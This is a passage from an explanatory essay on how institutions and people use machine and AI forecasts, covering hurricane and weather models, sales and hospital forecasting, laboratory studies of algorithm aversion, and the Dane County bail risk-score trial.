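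### Short horizons and ready-made questions

Nearly all of these results concern events a few weeks or months away, because researchers and traders don't want to wait decades for an answer. The FutureEval questions in spring 2026 all resolved by May. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that the benchmark's resolved questions were mostly those with the shortest horizons. Riviere thinks people still forecast better than AI systems over periods of years, but AI forecasters have not existed long enough for anyone to check. A council deciding where to build a flood wall needs a forecast for the next fifty years, and success over four months is weak evidence that a forecaster can provide one.

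Success in forecasting contests may not carry over to other kinds of question. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), experts at the Forecasting Research Institute judged that AI systems were still worse than top superforecasters at conditional forecasts, which futarchy relies on. The institute is testing causal forecasts in Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what would have happened.

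People also wrote the questions in these contests and set the exact rules for resolving them, which can take longer than making the forecast. The question about colds could refer to the number of colds or the number of people who catch one, and a health agency would have to choose between them before it could interpret a 7% chance. Mantic's co-founder told The Straits Times that the most advanced systems can now write their own questions, which would give them part of the job of deciding what to forecast.

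Nobody in these contests had to act on a forecast. The Pros and the bots answered separately, and Metaculus combined their answers with a fixed formula. An official who puts the chance of a flood at 6% and receives a bot's forecast of 12% has no such formula, and she may have to explain the decision if the river floods.

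## Institutions that already forecast by machine

Hurricane forecasters in the United States must reconcile their own judgment with a machine's forecast every six hours while a storm is active. The National Hurricane Center, which tracks tropical storms for the National Weather Service, began using AI models in its daily work in June 2025. It publishes the errors of its official forecasts next to those of the models its staff consulted. Few other institutions that forecast by machine publish a similar comparison.

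### Physics-based and AI weather models

Weather agencies were forecasting by machine long before they used AI. A physics-based model starts from measurements of temperature, pressure, humidity and wind, then solves equations for how the atmosphere will change, which can take a supercomputer hours. An AI model learns from decades of past weather how one state of the atmosphere tends to follow another, and can produce a forecast in minutes. Most agencies that adopt AI models keep the physics-based ones running.

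The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) began running its AI model operationally alongside its physics-based model on February 25, 2025. ECMWF (2025) reports that the AI model outperforms the physics-based one by up to 20% on many measures, including the tracks of tropical storms, and uses roughly a thousandth of the energy per forecast. In July the centre added a version that produces 51 slightly different forecasts at a time, and in May 2026 it upgraded the physics-based and AI systems together.

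The "up to 20%" figure is the model's best result on any measure, and the model does poorly at some tasks. According to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), it forecast hurricane strength less accurately than a simple forecast from climate records. In August 2026 the centre introduced a correction, only for the version that makes a single forecast, that cut the error by a factor of three when tested on 2025 storms.

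The physics-based system would be hard to retire. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) explains that AI weather models mostly learn from the European centre's reconstruction of past weather, and that they take their starting conditions from its physics-based system. An agency that switched off the older system to save money could therefore make its AI forecasts worse.

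The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) introduced three AI-driven global weather models in December 2025. One makes a single forecast, one makes 31, and a hybrid combines AI and physics-based forecasts. The 31-forecast model is about as accurate as its physics-based equivalent while using 9% of the computing resources, according to WeatherNation's *NOAA Deploys New Generation Of AI-Driven Global Weather Models*.

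### Hurricane forecasts in 2025 and 2026

A hurricane specialist compares several models, decides which ones best fit the storm and blends them into an official five-day forecast of its position and strength. In 2025, Google DeepMind's model was the most accurate of these for storm tracks. The table gives average track errors in nautical miles from *Forecast Verification Report 2025 Hurricane Season* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026).

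| Hours ahead | Atlantic, official | Atlantic, DeepMind | Eastern Pacific, official | Eastern Pacific, DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 31.1 | 26.4 | 27.3 | 27.5 |
| 48 | 49.2 | 41.4 | 41.1 | 38.7 |
| 72 | 81.4 | 66.5 | 52.6 | 45.3 |
| 96 | 113.9 | 111.7 | 77.8 | 56.7 |
| 120 | 168.5 | 173.1 | 111.9 | 87.3 |

Copying DeepMind's forecasts would have reduced the three-day error in the Atlantic by 18% and the five-day error in the eastern Pacific by 22%. The five-day figures are based on only 59 forecasts in the Atlantic and 49 in the Pacific, many of them for the same few storms.

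The specialists could use DeepMind's output when they made the official forecast, so the comparison is also not between people working alone and a machine. They gave the output less weight than it turned out to deserve, but the model was in its first season and had little operating record for them to judge it by.

The specialists were more accurate than the centre's automatic blend, which weights models by their past performance. Their three-day error in the Atlantic was 81.4 miles, while the blend's was 87.4. One possible reason is that the specialists could consider DeepMind's forecasts before the blends included them. The centre added the DeepMind model to some of its blends only in 2026, according to The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026).

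Human forecasters also did well against the models on storm strength. The official forecasts were more accurate than DeepMind's at every range in the eastern Pacific and about as accurate in the Atlantic. They also detected more cases of rapid strengthening than the models did over the 2023 to 2025 seasons, although DeepMind's model was available only for 2025.

The centre has been slow to acknowledge that, according to its own tables, DeepMind beat its official storm track forecast at most ranges in 2025. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett claims that the official forecast surpasses any individual model, but over several years that was true only of the physics-based models. DeepMind's lead seems to have grown since 2025. Unofficial figures from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the centre, put it as much as 30% ahead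 at five days for the 2026 season up to September 6, Local 10 reports. These figures probably come mostly from Pacific storms, because the Atlantic had only ten named storms all year, according to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026), and its one hurricane formed in October.

That hurricane, Isaias, was also the clearest case of specialists deferring to the model. Physics-based models at first predicted a track towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model predicted one towards the western Florida Panhandle. KSL's *Why the National Hurricane Center bet big on AI to forecast Isaias* reports that the specialists kept the official forecast close to DeepMind's from the start. The storm came ashore near Destin, in the Panhandle. The centre's director, Michael Brennan, said they relied on the model because it had a good record and the physics-based forecasts were inconsistent.

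The specialists kept their formal authority over the Isaias forecast, but much of the real authority lay in the model's output. They had rival models, a season of verified results, and live data from aircraft and satellites, so they weren't rubber-stamping the forecast in the sense Aghion and Tirole describe. But they had no explanation for the model's output. Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher, told KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026) that meteorologists were a little uncomfortable because they like to know why a forecast is right. Without that knowledge, it is harder to tell which storm the model will get wrong.

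### Accuracy and consistency

Part of the gap between the official forecast and DeepMind's is deliberate. The centre's specialists prefer to change a forecast gradually, because emergency managers can't start and stop an evacuation every six hours. Local 10 reports that the centre accepts some loss of accuracy for this reason.

Suppose a new model run moves the predicted landfall 60 miles east and the specialist moves the official forecast by only 20. If the shift is real, her forecast is 40 miles worse than the model's. If the next run moves the landfall back, she has spared a county unnecessary storm preparations. A table of average errors includes the extra 40 miles in the first case but doesn't measure the disruption avoided in the second.

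For example, when Hurricane Lowell passed close to Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind had a lower average track error than the official forecast, but its forecasts jumped around before settling on an eastward shift. The official forecast moved steadily east, and Franklin thought it had settled on the right track sooner. But Brennan praised the AI models for being more consistent than the physics-based ones during Isaias. If that becomes the usual pattern, specialists will have less reason to smooth the output by hand.

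### Editing the forecast and issuing warnings

The hurricane centre does not publish how often its specialists depart from a model's forecast, and a departure would be hard to define because they start from several models. The closest thing to a record of overrides comes from everyday weather forecasting. The Weather Service's 122 local offices produce forecasts of temperature, rain and wind on a grid covering the country, and staff sometimes spent up to four hours of a shift refining them, according to UCAR's *Introduction to the NWS National Blend of Global Models*. In 2020, the service described an automated blend of models as a common starting point for those offices.

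By April 2026, the blend had become the forecast for days four to seven across the contiguous United States. The National Weather Service (2026) says that its Weather Prediction Center makes "only minor edits", in consultation with local offices. The blend is now the default, which staff can override. The service does not say how many figures its staff change or whether the changes improve the forecast.

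People have kept more control over warnings. The hurricane centre issues a watch about 48 hours before it expects a dangerous storm surge or tropical-storm-force winds, and a warning about 36 hours before. State and local officials then decide whether to order an evacuation. People also chose these lead times, which are compromises between giving residents time to prepare and warning too many of them.

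The centre also sets a threshold for the cone that television forecasts show around a storm's expected path. The cone encloses a series of circles along the track, each large enough to contain two thirds of the centre's forecast errors from the past five years. For 2026, the circle for an Atlantic storm five days ahead has a radius of 200 nautical miles, 13 fewer than in 2025. As forecasts improve, the cone will cover fewer towns, but at any given lead time the storm's centre will still fall outside the circle about one time in three. If the centre chose nine tenths instead, many more people would see their town inside the cone, even with the same forecast.

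### Sales forecasts

Companies forecast sales to decide how much to order, and the forecast again leaves a threshold for someone to set. Suppose a shop makes 6 dollars on each coat it sells and loses 2 dollars on each one left over. It should order enough to meet demand with a probability of

6 / (6 + 2) = 75%.

Suppose a shop's software forecasts sales of 100 coats with a typical error of 20, and errors follow a bell curve. If the shop loses 6 dollars on each missed sale and 2 dollars on each leftover coat, it should order about 113, which gives it a 75% chance of meeting demand. If each leftover coat costs it 6 dollars instead, that chance falls to 50% and the order to 100. Whoever enters those costs can therefore change the order without changing the forecast.

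In 2018, Spencer Soper of Bloomberg reported in *Amazon's Clever Machines Are Moving From the Warehouse to Headquarters* that Amazon had shifted demand forecasting, ordering and price negotiation from its retail managers to algorithms, under an initiative that some employees called "hands off the wheel". This is a journalist's account rather than an operating record, so it can't show how much more accurate Amazon's forecasts became or how often managers still stepped in.

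Four other companies let researchers examine more than 60,000 of their forecasts for *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (2009), by Robert Fildes, Paul Goodwin and colleagues. At each company, software produced a forecast that planners could then adjust. The adjustments improved accuracy on average at three of the four companies. Larger adjustments tended to help, while smaller ones often made the forecast worse. Upward adjustments were much less likely to improve a forecast than downward ones, and were more often in the wrong direction, which suggests that the planners who made them were too optimistic.

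The result for large adjustments makes sense if planners make them when they know something specific that the software doesn't, for example that a supermarket has just agreed to a promotion. Private knowledge like this is a reason to give a person weight in a combined forecast. A planner who changes 1,000 units to 1,030 probably has no such news. She can improve the forecast by at most 30 units, and she may only be reacting to noise in last month's sales. A company could keep most of the benefit by asking planners to change the forecast only when they can give a reason for a substantial change.

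Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha (2020) ran a field experiment at a car parts retailer, where merchants could override a data-driven tool's stocking decisions. They measured profit because better accuracy doesn't guarantee better decisions. On average, the overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%. The losses came from mature and declining products, but overrides increased profitability for products whose sales were still growing. Merchants who talk to garages may see growth coming before it shows up in the past sales that the tool learns from.

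Both studies found that people's changes improve forecasts when the past is a poor guide and make them worse when it is a good one. A firm could therefore allow overrides for new products and restrict them for old ones. The merchants would keep real control over a small part of the catalogue, though a manager would have to decide when a product stops being new.

### Hospitals and central banks

Every National Health Service (NHS) trust in England can use a tool that predicts how many people will need emergency care, and 50 NHS organisations were using it by December 2025, according to *UK Government supports hospitals across England with AI tool* (Debbarma, 2025). The tool uses past admissions, temperature forecasts and the usual differences between days of the week to forecast demand over the coming days and weeks. Managers use the results to plan shifts and beds.

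If a forecasting tool predicts 400 patients with a typical error of 30, a hospital that staffs for 400 will be short of staff on about half of such days. Staffing for 438 would be enough nine days in ten, but it costs more. The hospital's managers, or whoever sets their budget, still decide how often it will run short.

The government expects shorter waits, but its announcement gives no figures for the tool's accuracy or for how often managers depart from its forecasts. It also doesn't specify what the tool replaced, which might have been a spreadsheet in one hospital and an experienced manager's guess in another. The number of users is therefore evidence of adoption but not of better forecasting. The tool is part of a government AI programme in which teams often had difficulty proving their projects' value early on, according to the Government Digital Service's *What we learned from the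 Prime Minister's AI Exemplars programme* (2026).

Central banks have published more about accuracy, although mostly in research papers. *Machine learning at central banks* (2017), a Bank of England working paper by Chiranjit Chakraborty and Andreas Joseph, tested machine learning on tasks that included forecasting British inflation two years ahead. Machine learning generally predicted better than traditional models. *Density forecasts of inflation* (2023), a European Central Bank paper by Michele Lenza, Inès Moutachaker and Joan Paredes, tested a large collection of decision trees on euro area inflation. The trees' forecasts were competitive in accuracy with good conventional models and surveys of professional forecasters.

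Lenza and colleagues also found that the trees' central forecasts moved closely with the bank's published forecasts, which combine models with staff judgment. In most of the bank's models, inflation responds in proportion to its causes, a restriction the trees do not have. The staff seem to have already been correcting for this restriction by judgment. A machine that reproduces those corrections could save work but would not change many forecasts.

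These papers test methods on past data and don't show how much a forecast influences the people who set interest rates. Dunn (2026) states in *The silent coup*, a New Statesman article, that the Bank of England uses machine learning to inform its interest rate decisions. "Inform" could cover anything from a background chart to the main forecast. The bank's rate-setting committee still votes on each decision, and the government sets the committee's inflation target.

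### AI forecasts in British policy advice

There is much less evidence about AI in policy advice, and little of it concerns forecasts. Dunn reports that the British government used AI to analyse departments' funding bids in its 2025 Spending Review, which set budgets for the following years. If so, software had a part in a major collective choice. But analysing a bid might mean summarising it, checking its costs or predicting its results, and only predicting its results is forecasting.

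A representative of an AI company also told Dunn that the government uses the firm's products to analyse new education and defence policies, though vendors have an interest in making their products sound important. Dunn claims more broadly that officials are quietly handing over control of the advice behind government decisions. He bases this on dozens of interviews, mostly with people who asked him not to name them. Such sources can reveal things that a government would rather not publish, but outsiders cannot check how typical they are.

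James Ancell, who led the Cabinet Office's foresight team, describes three possible scenarios for the next five years in the Government Analysis Function's *How AI will reshape government analysis*. In one, called "Prediction Engines", AI predicts the results of policies and analysts help ministers interpret the predictions. His team had built more modest tools, including a system that scans world news for emerging issues. Experts still had to review its output before it reached policymakers. Ancell had also explored simulating British infrastructure to test policies.

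Such tools should be compared with policymaking as it is actually practised, not with an ideal process. *How AI can transform policymaking* (Gilbert, 2026) describes a reform of the probation service in England and Wales that began in 2014, for which the Ministry of Justice had forecast 10.4 billion pounds of economic benefit. The share of offenders who reoffended fell slightly, but reoffenders committed 22% more offences each, and ending the contracts early cost another 467 million pounds. An AI forecast might have been less optimistic. However, while the hurricane centre can check a three-day forecast in three days, reoffending figures take two years to arrive, so officials would have been just as slow to discover a mistake in an AI forecast.

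### Dependence on suppliers

Dunn is also concerned that the language models used in British government come from American and Chinese companies, whose owners may not share elected ministers' priorities. Weather agencies also depend on outside suppliers. NOAA made its main AI model by further training one from Google DeepMind, as Wang, Cui and colleagues (2025) explain in *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications*. The hurricane centre's best model for predicting storm tracks belongs to Google and was unavailable for the first few storms of 2025.

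The weather agencies have ways to limit this dependence. The hurricane centre helped Google train its model on the centre's own storm records, so it knows something about the data behind the forecasts. It scores every model against the same storms and reviews which models go into its automatic blends before each season. If Google withdrew its model or a new version performed badly, the specialists could still forecast with the other models, though with larger errors.

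A ministry that asks a chatbot how a policy will turn out has fewer protections. It can switch to another company's model, but it probably has no record of how either model performed on similar questions. It could build that record by writing down each forecast and later comparing it with the outcome, as the hurricane centre does. This would take years for most policies, and a supplier may have replaced its model several times by then.

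### Selective adoption and missing records

Institutions choose when to switch to machine forecasts and which decisions to automate, so their records can make a machine look better than it is. Suppose a retailer uses software to forecast the 900 products with steady sales and leaves managers the 100 with erratic ones. The software's average error might be 10% and the managers' 40%, even if the managers would have forecast the steady products just as accurately. The records can also omit failures. Michael Lowry, a hurricane specialist in Miami, told KJZZ that there are many unproven AI weather models, and a model that performs badly in testing may never be put into use.

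Override rates would help, but a rate alone is weak evidence of whether people were right to intervene. A useful record would contain the machine's original forecast, the final forecast and the outcome for each case. The company data that Fildes and colleagues studied had all three, so they could separate the adjustments that improved the forecast from those that made it worse. The hurricane centre's tables come close to this, but the specialists see the models before they forecast, so nobody knows what they would have predicted without the models.

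A hospital that uses the NHS tool could start such a record with little work by saving each forecast before a manager changes it and then noting how many patients came.

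## Laboratory experiments on how people use machine forecasts

Few institutions record what their staff would have forecast without a machine, but psychologists can collect this information in the laboratory. In the standard design, a participant makes an estimate, sees the advice and then gives a final answer. Participants often earn a small bonus for accuracy.

### Weight on advice

The usual measure of how far the advice moved someone is the weight on advice:

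weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

Someone who starts at 40, sees advice of 60 and moves to 55 has moved 15 of the 20 points, so her weight on advice is 0.75. Ignoring the advice gives 0 and copying it gives 1. The measure is erratic when the first estimate is close to the advice. If she starts at 58 and the advice is 60, moving one point gives a weight of 0.5. If she starts at 60, the weight can't be calculated, however much she trusts the adviser.

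A weight of 0.75 on advice may be too high or too low, depending on how accurate the advice and the person's own estimate are and how much their errors overlap. According to *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), the best weight for advice from one randomly chosen person is generally 0.5, but people tend to move only 30% to 35% of the way toward the advice.

### The same advice under two labels

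Logg and her colleagues tested whether people resist advice because it comes from a machine. They asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, then showed them all the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound below his actual weight. On average, participants moved their guesses 45% of the way toward the advice when it was labeled as coming from an algorithm, and 30% when it was labeled as coming from other people. Both labels were true because the algorithm averaged other people's guesses.

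The same thing happened when people forecast how high songs would place in the charts (0.37 against 0.21) and how much one stranger would like another (0.38 against 0.26). The researchers gave 119 academics a description of the attraction experiment, and on average the academics predicted the opposite result.

People can prefer an algorithm and still give it too little weight. In another experiment, participants knew that the algorithm had averaged 314 people's estimates, while the human advice came from one of those people. Logg and colleagues put the ideal weights at 1 for the algorithm and 0.5 for the person. Participants gave the algorithm a weight of 0.34 and the person 0.24, so they underweighted the algorithm by more.

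The human advisers in these experiments were mostly strangers with no special knowledge. An official would be more likely to compare a flood model's forecast with that of a colleague who has watched the river for twenty years. In an earlier study that Logg and colleagues cite, people who imagined they were patients followed a doctor's recommendation for an operation more often than a computer's.

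### Losing confidence after errors

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, found that people often avoid an algorithm even when it forecasts better than a person. Participants predicted either how well business students had done or how US states ranked by number of airline passengers. Before the main task, some participants saw a statistical model's forecasts alongside the right answers. Others saw a person's forecasts, both sets, or neither. Everyone then chose whether to stake a bonus on the model's forecasts or on a person's, usually their own.

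The model was more accurate than people in all five studies. People's errors were 15% to 29% larger than the model's in the forecasts about students and nearly twice as large in the forecasts of airline passengers. The 741 participants who saw both sets of forecasts were among the least likely to choose the model, even though 610 of them saw it do better. Those 610 were also less likely to choose it than people who had not seen it perform, although in one study the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

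Dietvorst and his colleagues call this algorithm aversion. People lost confidence in the model after seeing its mistakes in all four studies that tested for this effect. They clearly lost confidence in a person after seeing that person's mistakes in only one of the studies, even though those mistakes were larger than the model's. Noticing errors is one of the four powers of control, but it can lead to a worse choice if people forgive their own errors more easily than the machine's.

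### Why the results differ

Logg and colleagues' participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes. In Dietvorst and colleagues' studies, participants who had not seen the model make mistakes either preferred it or were about evenly split. The two sets of results are therefore compatible.

Whether people choose an algorithm also depends on the alternative. Logg and colleagues reran the airline task without showing anyone the model's past performance. They found that 88% of people chose the model when the alternative was another participant's estimate, and 66% when it was their own.

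The experiments also measure different things. A participant who would give a model's forecast a weight of 0.4 counts as using it in an experiment that measures weight on advice, but she may count as rejecting it in one that makes her choose between the model's forecast and her own. The all-or-nothing choice resembles an agency's decision to adopt a system, while weight on advice is closer to an official's decision about a single case. An agency might reject a good system after one embarrassing failure, even though its officials would have relied on it heavily.

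Experience can also reduce the weight people give to advice. Logg and colleagues gave the same tasks to 70 US national security professionals and 301 people recruited online. The tasks included forecasting whether Britain would formally start leaving the European Union by July 2017. The professionals gave little weight to advice, whether it came from an algorithm or from other people. Their forecasts were less accurate than the online group's when both groups received algorithmic advice. The accuracy result is weak evidence about expert forecasting in general because it comes from only three questions.

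Such differences may explain why researchers find no general preference when they ask about many situations. *In Praise of Computation* found that people were about equally divided when they simply chose between a human and an algorithm across diverse settings. Many moved towards the algorithm after learning something about it, but many others did not.

### A small power to adjust

People accept an algorithm more readily if they can change its forecasts. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) told all participants a model's average error and asked them to choose between its forecasts and their own. The rules for changing the model's forecasts varied. The table shows how many chose the model.

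| What participants could change | Test scores (laboratory) | Airline passengers (online) | Test scores (online) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32% | 47% | 47% |
| Every forecast, by a limited amount | 76% | 75% | 68% to 71% |
| Half of the forecasts, by any amount | 73% | 77% | – |

The size of the permitted change made little difference. In the last column, 71% chose the model when they could move its forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, and 68% did when they could move them by only 2.

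This greater acceptance did not always improve the forecasts. In the airline study, people who could freely change half of the forecasts were much more likely to use the model than people who could change none, but they were about equally accurate. Those in the first group who used the model moved the forecasts they could change by an average of about four places in the ranking. People who could move every forecast by up to five places moved them by about two on average, and were somewhat more accurate.

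When accuracy improved, it was because more people used the model. In a later round of forecasts about test scores, people who made limited adjustments to the model's forecasts missed by 17.9 percentiles on average, essentially the same as the 18.2 for people who left them unchanged. People who relied on their own forecasts missed by 24.5. Participants chose their own method, so part of the gap may reflect differences between the people who chose each one.

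A manager who wants staff to accept a new system could therefore let them make very small changes to its output. Suppose the river town evacuates at a 10% chance of flooding and lets its official move the forecast by up to 2 percentage points. She can change the decision only when the forecast is between about 8% and 12%, so at 15% the town evacuates even if she disagrees.

People who can adjust a model's forecasts may feel in charge even when their control is slight. Participants who could adjust the model were more satisfied with the process than those who could not, and their satisfaction fell less when they learned how far the forecasts had missed. They were also more likely to use the model unchanged in the next round (30%, compared with 12%). A token override could therefore make staff less critical of a system while leaving most decisions to whoever designed it.

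People tend to stay close to a model's forecast even when they can change it freely. In the laboratory study of test scores, participants who saw the model's forecasts and could use them however they liked made forecasts that differed from the model's by 8 percentiles on average, compared with 19 for participants who didn't see the model's forecasts.

### When people and AI work together

With ideal weights, a combination of two forecasts should be at least as accurate as the better one, but people do not combine forecasts this well. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled more than 100 experimental studies on many kinds of task. They found that combinations of humans and AI performed worse on average than whichever of the two did better alone. The difference was −0.23 in Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two averages divided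 by the typical spread of individual scores.

The combinations brought gains when the people were better than the AI, but losses when the AI was better. Suppose an official alone is right in about 60% of cases, a machine alone in about 90%, and the official with the machine's advice in about 80%. The advice raises her accuracy by 20 points, but she is still 10 points less accurate than the machine alone. A study that never tested the machine alone would show only the improvement.

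*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) updates earlier work with 420 papers on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would do better than about 70% of people without it. But only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons also tested the AI alone. In those, people with AI did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.35 standard deviations. The gap shrinks to 0.20 when eight unusual experiments are left out.

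Both figures are somewhat uncertain. Smaller experiments reported larger benefits from AI, so 0.53 may be too high. The −0.35 may exaggerate the loss, because the combination is compared with whichever scored higher, the person or the AI, and if the two are equally good, one will still score higher by chance. AI agents also selected the papers and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, which they describe as a sanity check.

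Teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. A flood service, for example, could have the model estimate the river's height while an official reports blocked roads and broken gauges. However, the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways too, so the division may not have caused the improvement.

### Faith in a prediction that nobody made

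A forecast can also affect people who never see it. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, tested this with a version of Newcomb's paradox, a thought experiment from decision theory. Participants could take Box B alone or both Box A and Box B. Box A always held 1 dollar. Box B held 3 dollars if an AI system had predicted that they would take only Box B, and nothing if it had predicted both. The contents were fixed before participants chose, so taking both boxes always paid a dollar more than taking Box B alone.

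The AI system made no real predictions. In the first study, a program treated every participant as someone who would take only Box B. Of the participants who believed an AI had predicted their choice, 41% gave up the guaranteed dollar, compared with 26% of those who believed a random wheel had filled the box. In a second study with 601 people, the shares were 42% to 45% with the AI and 15% with a random device. Chatting with an AI system beforehand made no clear difference.

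Leaving the dollar can make sense to someone who treats her own choice as evidence of what the AI predicted. If she thinks the AI is right with probability q, she expects 3q dollars from taking Box B alone and 1 + 3(1 − q) dollars from taking both, so Box B alone looks better only if q is above two thirds. Participants in the second study put the AI's accuracy at about 62% on average, which is below that threshold, and those who left the dollar did not rate its accuracy clearly higher than those who took it. Belief in the AI's accuracy therefore doesn't fully explain the result. Naito and Shirado suggest that people also differ in how strongly they tend to act as they expect themselves to.

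In another study, people played five rounds and saw the supposed prediction after each one. One group was always told the prediction was that they would take both boxes, and a second group always got the opposite prediction. In the last round, 31% of the first group still left the dollar. That was twice the share in the earlier random condition, although people in that condition had played only once. Across the two groups, the program's accuracy rose from 51% to 59%, even though its predictions never changed. Naito and Shirado call this a self-fulfilling prophecy. Part of the rise may be ordinary learning, since people who keep finding Box B empty have a good reason to take the dollar.

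The effect also occurs when human experts make the prediction. In imagined situations with the same structure, people gave up the extra benefit in 27% of cases when an AI had made the prediction, 37% when human experts had, and 11% when there was no prediction. In one situation, a company had interviewed a job applicant and already made its decision, based on a prediction of whether she would interview elsewhere. Some participants turned down a second company's interview, although going could no longer hurt their chances with the first. An employer might be able to influence applicants in this way just by claiming to use a forecasting system.

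### What the laboratory leaves out

Experiments can isolate causes that institutional records cannot. If two groups see identical advice and only the label naming its source differs, the label must explain any difference beyond chance. But the participants in these studies had only a few dollars at stake and would not have to justify a mistake. A real official who is responsible for her decisions might follow the machine because departing from it would be hard to defend, or ignore it because she would be blamed if it was wrong.

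The experiments also leave out workload and habit. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants made 20 forecasts in about 20 minutes, with nothing else to do. A duty officer may have other emergencies and less time to check each forecast. After five years with a system, she may have stopped checking it, or she may know exactly which storms it gets wrong. An experiment that lasts less than an hour can't show which is more likely.

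Participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments also had little chance to add anything useful, because they were given the same facts the model used. Real planners and officials sometimes have information the software lacks. These experiments are therefore better evidence about how people treat a machine's forecast than about whether an institution should let them override it.

Judges work in conditions especially unlike those of an experiment. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that experiments simplify the information available in a courtroom, where a judge may notice both a defendant's remorse and irrelevant details of his manner. They also report that judges often override risk scores, so a volunteer's willingness to follow an algorithm for a small bonus may be a poor guide to what judges do.

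## Field studies of risk scores in courts, child protection and admissions

From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, court staff in Dane County, Wisconsin, printed a risk score for about half of the people who had a first bail hearing and withheld it for the rest. The official running the hearing was deciding real cases and could ignore the score. Field studies like this can show how much officials defer to a forecast when someone's freedom depends on the decision.

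### The Dane County trial

Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, describe what they believe was the first randomised trial of a risk score's effect on judges' decisions in real criminal cases. The tool was the Public Safety Assessment, which rates the risk that a defendant will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A second formula combined these ratings with local policy to recommend either cash bail or a signature bond (a signed promise to return to court).

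A clerk numbered the cases in the order they arrived. If the last digit was even, staff gave the judge a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the facts behind them. Nobody else knew which number was coming next, so prosecutors could not time a case to get a score or avoid one. In every case, the judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest. Defence lawyers sometimes added details about the defendant's job and family.

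The first results cover 1,891 cases. The judge gave signature bonds to 705 of the 943 defendants whose scores were hidden and to 705 of the 948 whose scores were on the printout. Imai and colleagues concluded that the score had little overall effect.

Some changes cancelled out, leaving the totals identical. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compared the judge's decisions with the recommendations, which staff calculated for every case. The percentages below come from their counts.

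| Recommendation | Cash bail when the judge did not see it | Cash bail when the judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bail | 43% (149 of 344) | 52% (173 of 335) |
| Signature bond | 15% (89 of 599) | 11% (70 of 613) |
| All cases | 25% (238 of 943) | 26% (243 of 948) |

The judge moved towards the recommendation in both groups. The shift was larger in the first group but affected more people in the second, so the total barely changed.

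The printout may also have affected men and women differently. Women got cash bail in 21% of cases without the printout and 16% with it, while the figure for men rose from 26% to 28%. Imai and colleagues call this evidence suggestive at most, and differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

### Agreement and influence

The judge's decisions matched 76% of the recommendations shown on the printouts and 70% of those kept hidden. The judge would therefore have agreed with most of the recommendations without seeing them, and showing them increased agreement by slightly less than 6 percentage points, or about one case in 18.

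Even the 70% overstates how similar the judge and the formula were. The judge's decisions and the formula's recommendations were mostly signature bonds, so they would often have matched by chance. If the judge had imposed cash bail on the same number of people but picked them at random, the two would still have matched in about 57% of cases.

One case in 18 is a net figure, so the printout may have changed more decisions than that. If it had moved the judge towards the recommendation in 8% of cases and away from it in 2%, it would have changed 10% of the decisions, but agreement would have risen by the same 6 points.

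Watching a hearing does not show whether the score changed the decision either. Urban Milwaukee's *Algorithms Can Decide Pre-Trial Jail* describes a Dane County hearing in which the prosecution wanted a $300 cash bond for a man accused of attacking his fiancée. The court commissioner called it "a close call" and went along with the score, which meant a signature bond. In a case that close, he might have chosen the signature bond without the score.

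The trial may also have mismeasured the score's influence. In *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, Raji and Liu (2025) point out that only one judge took part and saw the score in only some cases. The judge might have ignored every printout to treat all defendants consistently, or learned how the formula scored defendants and applied that when there was no printout. Either response would narrow the gap between 70% and 76%, so a score that the judge saw every time could have more influence than the trial suggests. But daily use could also reduce its influence, if the judge grew tired of high-risk warnings or saw many of them turn out wrong.

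### The judge, the score or both

It is harder to find out whether the score improved the judge's decisions because, as in the New York bail data, the records don't show how defendants who got cash bail would have behaved without it. Ben-Michael and colleagues dealt with this by comparing cases randomly assigned to be decided with or without the score. Suppose 70% of defendants would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. Random assignment makes that share about the same in both groups. If 52% of defendants in the group without the score get a signature bond and stay out of trouble, another 18% get cash bail they don't need. If the figure is 53% with the score, 17% get unnecessary cash bail. The researchers don't know the true share, but it cancels out when they compare the two groups.

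By this method, the recommendations did not measurably improve the judge's accuracy. The trial had no group in which the formula decided alone, so the researchers could calculate only a range for how it would have compared with the judge. The finding mentioned earlier, that the formula would have imposed more unnecessary cash bail, is based on that range.

Whether that makes the judge better than the formula depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. When the aim is to prevent missed court dates, the data clearly show that the judge does better only if an unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed date. When the aim is to prevent violent crime, they clearly show that the judge does better if an unnecessary cash bail is at least 0.35 times as bad as a violent crime. Many people would say that a violent crime is much more than three times as bad as an unnecessary cash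 bail, and for them the comparison is inconclusive. The data did not clearly show that the formula does better at any weighting the researchers tried.

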